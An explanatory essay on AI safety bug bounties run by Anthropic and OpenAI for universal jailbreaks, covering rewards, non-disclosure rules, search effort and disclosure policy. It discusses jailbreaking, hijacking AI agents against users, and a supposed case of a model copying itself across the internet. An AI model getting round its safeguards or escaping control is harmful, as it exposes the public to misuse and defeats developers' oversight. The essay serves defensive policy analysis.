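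In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased safeguards. The following May, Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 for an updated version of the safeguards, then moved participants to its new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now runs continuously and is limited to biological threats. It pays up to $35,000 and provides free access to a model for testing.

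OpenAI's first biology bounty, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the offer for a new model in September. The next round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), covered the model in only one product and cut the questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the program into a continuous private scheme and doubled the main reward.

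| Announced | Target | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic's unreleased safeguards | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's updated safeguards | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in one product | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | $50,000 |

Both companies vet applicants and make them sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids participants from disclosing any jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. When OpenAI raised its reward, it did not say how many people had earned the old one. The increase could mean that jailbreaks had become harder to find, that too few skilled people were applying, or that OpenAI valued the reports more.

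### How long a jailbreak takes to find

Anthropic has published more about its results. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its safeguards in the 2024 round. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. In February 2025 the company let the public attack an improved version for a week, and 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

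These results give a rough idea of how much work an attacker would need to do. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours of searching on average. One attacker who tries for ten hours has about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one. But if a thousand attackers each try for ten hours, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one of them succeeds and can tell the others. So attackers as a group may find a jailbreak anyway, even if nearly every individual attacker would fail.

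A single success is very weak evidence for an average, and the hunters had advantages over real attackers. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the safeguards unchanged all week, whereas in ordinary use it could investigate suspicious users and update its defences. But some attackers may be more skilled or more patient than the average participant.

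A search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. If finding one took 1,000 hours on average, a 1,000-hour search would still fail 37 per cent of the time.

Other testers have usually bypassed AI safeguards. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) says that the AI Security Institute did so in every system it tested, although the safeguards were getting better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. They also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. At least some wrongdoers are therefore already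 looking for ways to misuse AI, which is a good reason to pay honest people to look too.

The rewards are low for the work involved. At 3,700 hours per jailbreak, a $50,000 reward comes to less than $14 an hour. A skilled hunter may be many times faster than average, but most participants can't be doing it for the money. Companies might get more searching by paying experts for their time, whether or not the experts find anything.

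### Whether the sponsor can fix it

Reporting a broken safeguard protects people only if the company can fix the safeguard. Google doesn't reward reports of jailbreaks because it says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

Both may be right, but about different kinds of repair. Changing how a model behaves can mean retraining it, and the new version may fail in other ways. Anthropic's schemes focus on classifiers, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. The company says it can quickly adapt these to new attacks without rebuilding the model. A bounty for breaking a classifier is therefore more like a software bounty than a bounty for finding any undesirable behavior is.

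OpenAI set similar limits in March 2026, when it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The program mainly covers ways of turning AI agents against their users, exposing company secrets or getting round account restrictions. It excludes general jailbreaks, but OpenAI will consider other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The top reward is $7,500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

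*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises this scheme as too narrow. The post counted only six rewarded reports, with an average recent payment of $250. *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that OpenAI's ordinary security bounty had rewarded 409 flaws in about three years, though that bounty had been open longer and covered more familiar problems. The newer scheme's low count might mean that OpenAI's products are robust, that few people are looking, or that the company rejects too many reports. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI doesn't publish its decisions.

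The post also objects to a rule that an attack which hijacks someone's agent must work at least half the time to qualify. An attack that works one time in ten would succeed about a hundred times if a criminal tried it on a thousand people. The rule saves OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some flaws that attackers would want.

A bounty with a narrow scope can also miss the flaw that ends up mattering. Anthropic's bounty looked for universal jailbreaks of Fable 5, but within days of the model's launch, an alleged narrow jailbreak related to cyberattacks led the American government to shut down access to it. Anthropic said it had not received any worrying narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. It defended its approach of making universal jailbreaks very hard to find and using monitoring to catch the rest. It then opened a separate, unpaid channel where anyone can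 report cyber jailbreaks without signing a non-disclosure agreement.

### Levermore's case for trials

Patrick Levermore made an early case for these schemes in a report he wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in the first half of 2023. He thought "safety bounties" were worth trying, at roughly $50,000 to $500,000 each. They could produce convincing examples of AI going wrong, reveal the most common kinds of attack, and bring new people into testing models. Software bounties seemed to attract about one participant for every $50 in prizes.

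Cheap participation doesn't guarantee useful results. In 2022 OpenAI held a contest for feedback on harmful or mistaken answers from ChatGPT. It received 1,500 entries for $10,000 in credits, or about $7 per entry. One researcher told Levermore that OpenAI's researchers learned nothing valuable from the entries, though they got more examples of known problems. The researcher mostly blamed how OpenAI had set up the contest.

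Levermore expected safety bounties to work less well than software bounties because AI flaws are harder to fix. Programmers can often patch a software bug and check that the fix worked, but many AI flaws can't be fixed until a later model. Bounty hunters therefore get slower feedback, and the company finds it harder to tell whether the bounty worked. The harm may also fall on the public rather than the company, which gives the company less reason to pay.

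In the scheme that Levermore ranked highest, an independent organisation would define dangerous abilities and pay up to $1 million to anyone who showed that a publicly available model had one that professional testers had missed. Precise criteria and large prizes would attract talented people. But the argument that attackers would find these abilities anyway fits this scheme rather badly. The biggest prizes would go for abilities that hardly anyone else could have found, and the organisation awarding the prizes could not fix the model. Levermore therefore wanted the developer's cooperation, and caution about publishing directly harmful results until the developer had dealt with them.

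Levermore recommended three schemes and ranked lowest the one in which trusted hunters test a company's private systems. That scheme is closest to what Anthropic and OpenAI later did. It also fits the argument much better, because the company hears of a problem first and can change the system, but the public may never learn what the hunters found. Levermore worried that bounties would suppress useful warnings by paying people to report privately what they would otherwise have posted online, and the later non-disclosure agreements suggest that he was right.

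### Training hunters and causing accidents

Alex Rice, then chief technology officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, made the usual argument to Levermore that well-resourced people with bad intentions would probably find any dangerous misuse anyway. Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at the testing organisation ARC Evals, was more concerned that bounty hunters would share techniques that others could use.

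Rice's argument is about well-resourced attackers, while Wijk's concern applies mainly to attackers who would not have found the techniques on their own. A private report helps with both, as long as it stays private. But hunters talk to one another, and a successful one has seen the dangerous answers as well as the technique for getting them. Vetting matters more here than in most software bounties, because the hunter may still remember those answers after the company changes its safeguards.

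Critics also fear that bounties train people who later turn to crime. Rice thought this was exceptionally rare, and pointed out that criminal groups already train their own hackers. He had a commercial interest in bounties, but the reports about Boko Haram support his second point. Still, bounty schemes teach far more people than they pay. HackerOne had about a million registered users in 2021, and fewer than 1 per cent of its accounts had ever earned a cash reward. In its surveys, learning new skills was a stronger motive than money. Nobody has measured how many of the unpaid users misuse what they learn, or how many would have learned it elsewhere.

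Levermore was not confident that bounties would remain beneficial as AI became more capable. Greater capability makes a leaked jailbreak more dangerous, but it does the same for one an attacker finds independently, so it isn't by itself a reason against searching. Searching becomes harder to justify if repairs become slower or if the search itself can cause a disaster. A bounty hunter trying to show that a model could copy itself across the internet might cause it to do so outside a controlled environment. The argument that an attacker would have done it anyway would be weak here, since few attackers would want to release a system they could not control.

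Levermore recommended reviewing each year whether public testing was still safe and how much access hunters should have, and stopping the bounties if they became too risky. In September 2025, the British agencies responsible for cyber security and AI security said the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic had since launched could help in the way that vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

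### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards for every user at once. If it has published the weights, people can keep using the old version or remove the safeguards themselves. The best time for a bounty on such a model is before release, when the developer can still fix the problem or decide not to publish. A finding made after release may help with the next model, but it can't protect anyone from copies of the released one.

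Open models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards matter. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reports that an American government evaluation found DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model released in April 2026, to be about eight months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. If that gap is typical, a new closed model's safeguards protect against cyber misuse for roughly eight months. After that, an attacker can download an open model of similar ability and won't need a jailbreak. The gap may differ in biology.

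This weakens the case for paying people to break safeguards on old models, but not on new ones. A jailbreak found in a new model's first month could give attackers seven months of help that no open model would provide. OpenAI's rules are consistent with this, since its biology scheme stopped accepting findings about GPT-5.5 in late July 2026 and switched to GPT-5.6.

### Designing a scheme around the argument

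A sponsor who pays because attackers would find the same thing anyway should buy what attackers are likely to look for. It should pay for demonstrations rather than ideas, and for a narrow list of serious harms rather than "anything dangerous". Anthropic and several other companies have proposed a way of scoring jailbreaks that would help. Quartz (2026) reports that the score would depend on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how broad that ability is, how easily someone could use it for an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A company could then prioritise jailbreaks that add a lot of ability and are easy to find, since those are the ones attackers are most likely to find first.

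The present rewards favour difficult discoveries over easy ones, which is reasonable if the company's own staff already find the easy ones. Anthropic also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that people have seen on social media or public forums, where others already know about them. It also hires firms to watch forums and black markets for such jailbreaks.

Reports should be private while the company prepares a fix, but the argument doesn't justify keeping them secret permanently. Once the company has fixed a jailbreak, secrecy mostly protects the company's reputation. If the same jailbreak works on other models, secrecy also keeps their developers from fixing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether current agreements allow a hunter to tell those developers. They propose agreements that keep dangerous answers and full prompts secret but let hunters tell governments and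 other affected companies, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

The sponsor also has to be willing to act. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may be reluctant to acknowledge such reports because a record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them later. They want an independent clearing house to grade reports, alert every affected company and publish how long fixes take. Gleave has a stake in this, since he runs a non-profit that tests models for developers, but companies that grade reports about their own products have a stronger interest in playing them down.

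The sponsor of an ideas contest could pay only for ideas that come with a practical countermeasure, a condition OpenAI later set for unusual flaws. That would exclude many frightening stories and a few real dangers that nobody yet knows how to prevent. People who find such a danger could still report it privately, without a prize that encourages hundreds of others to look for more.
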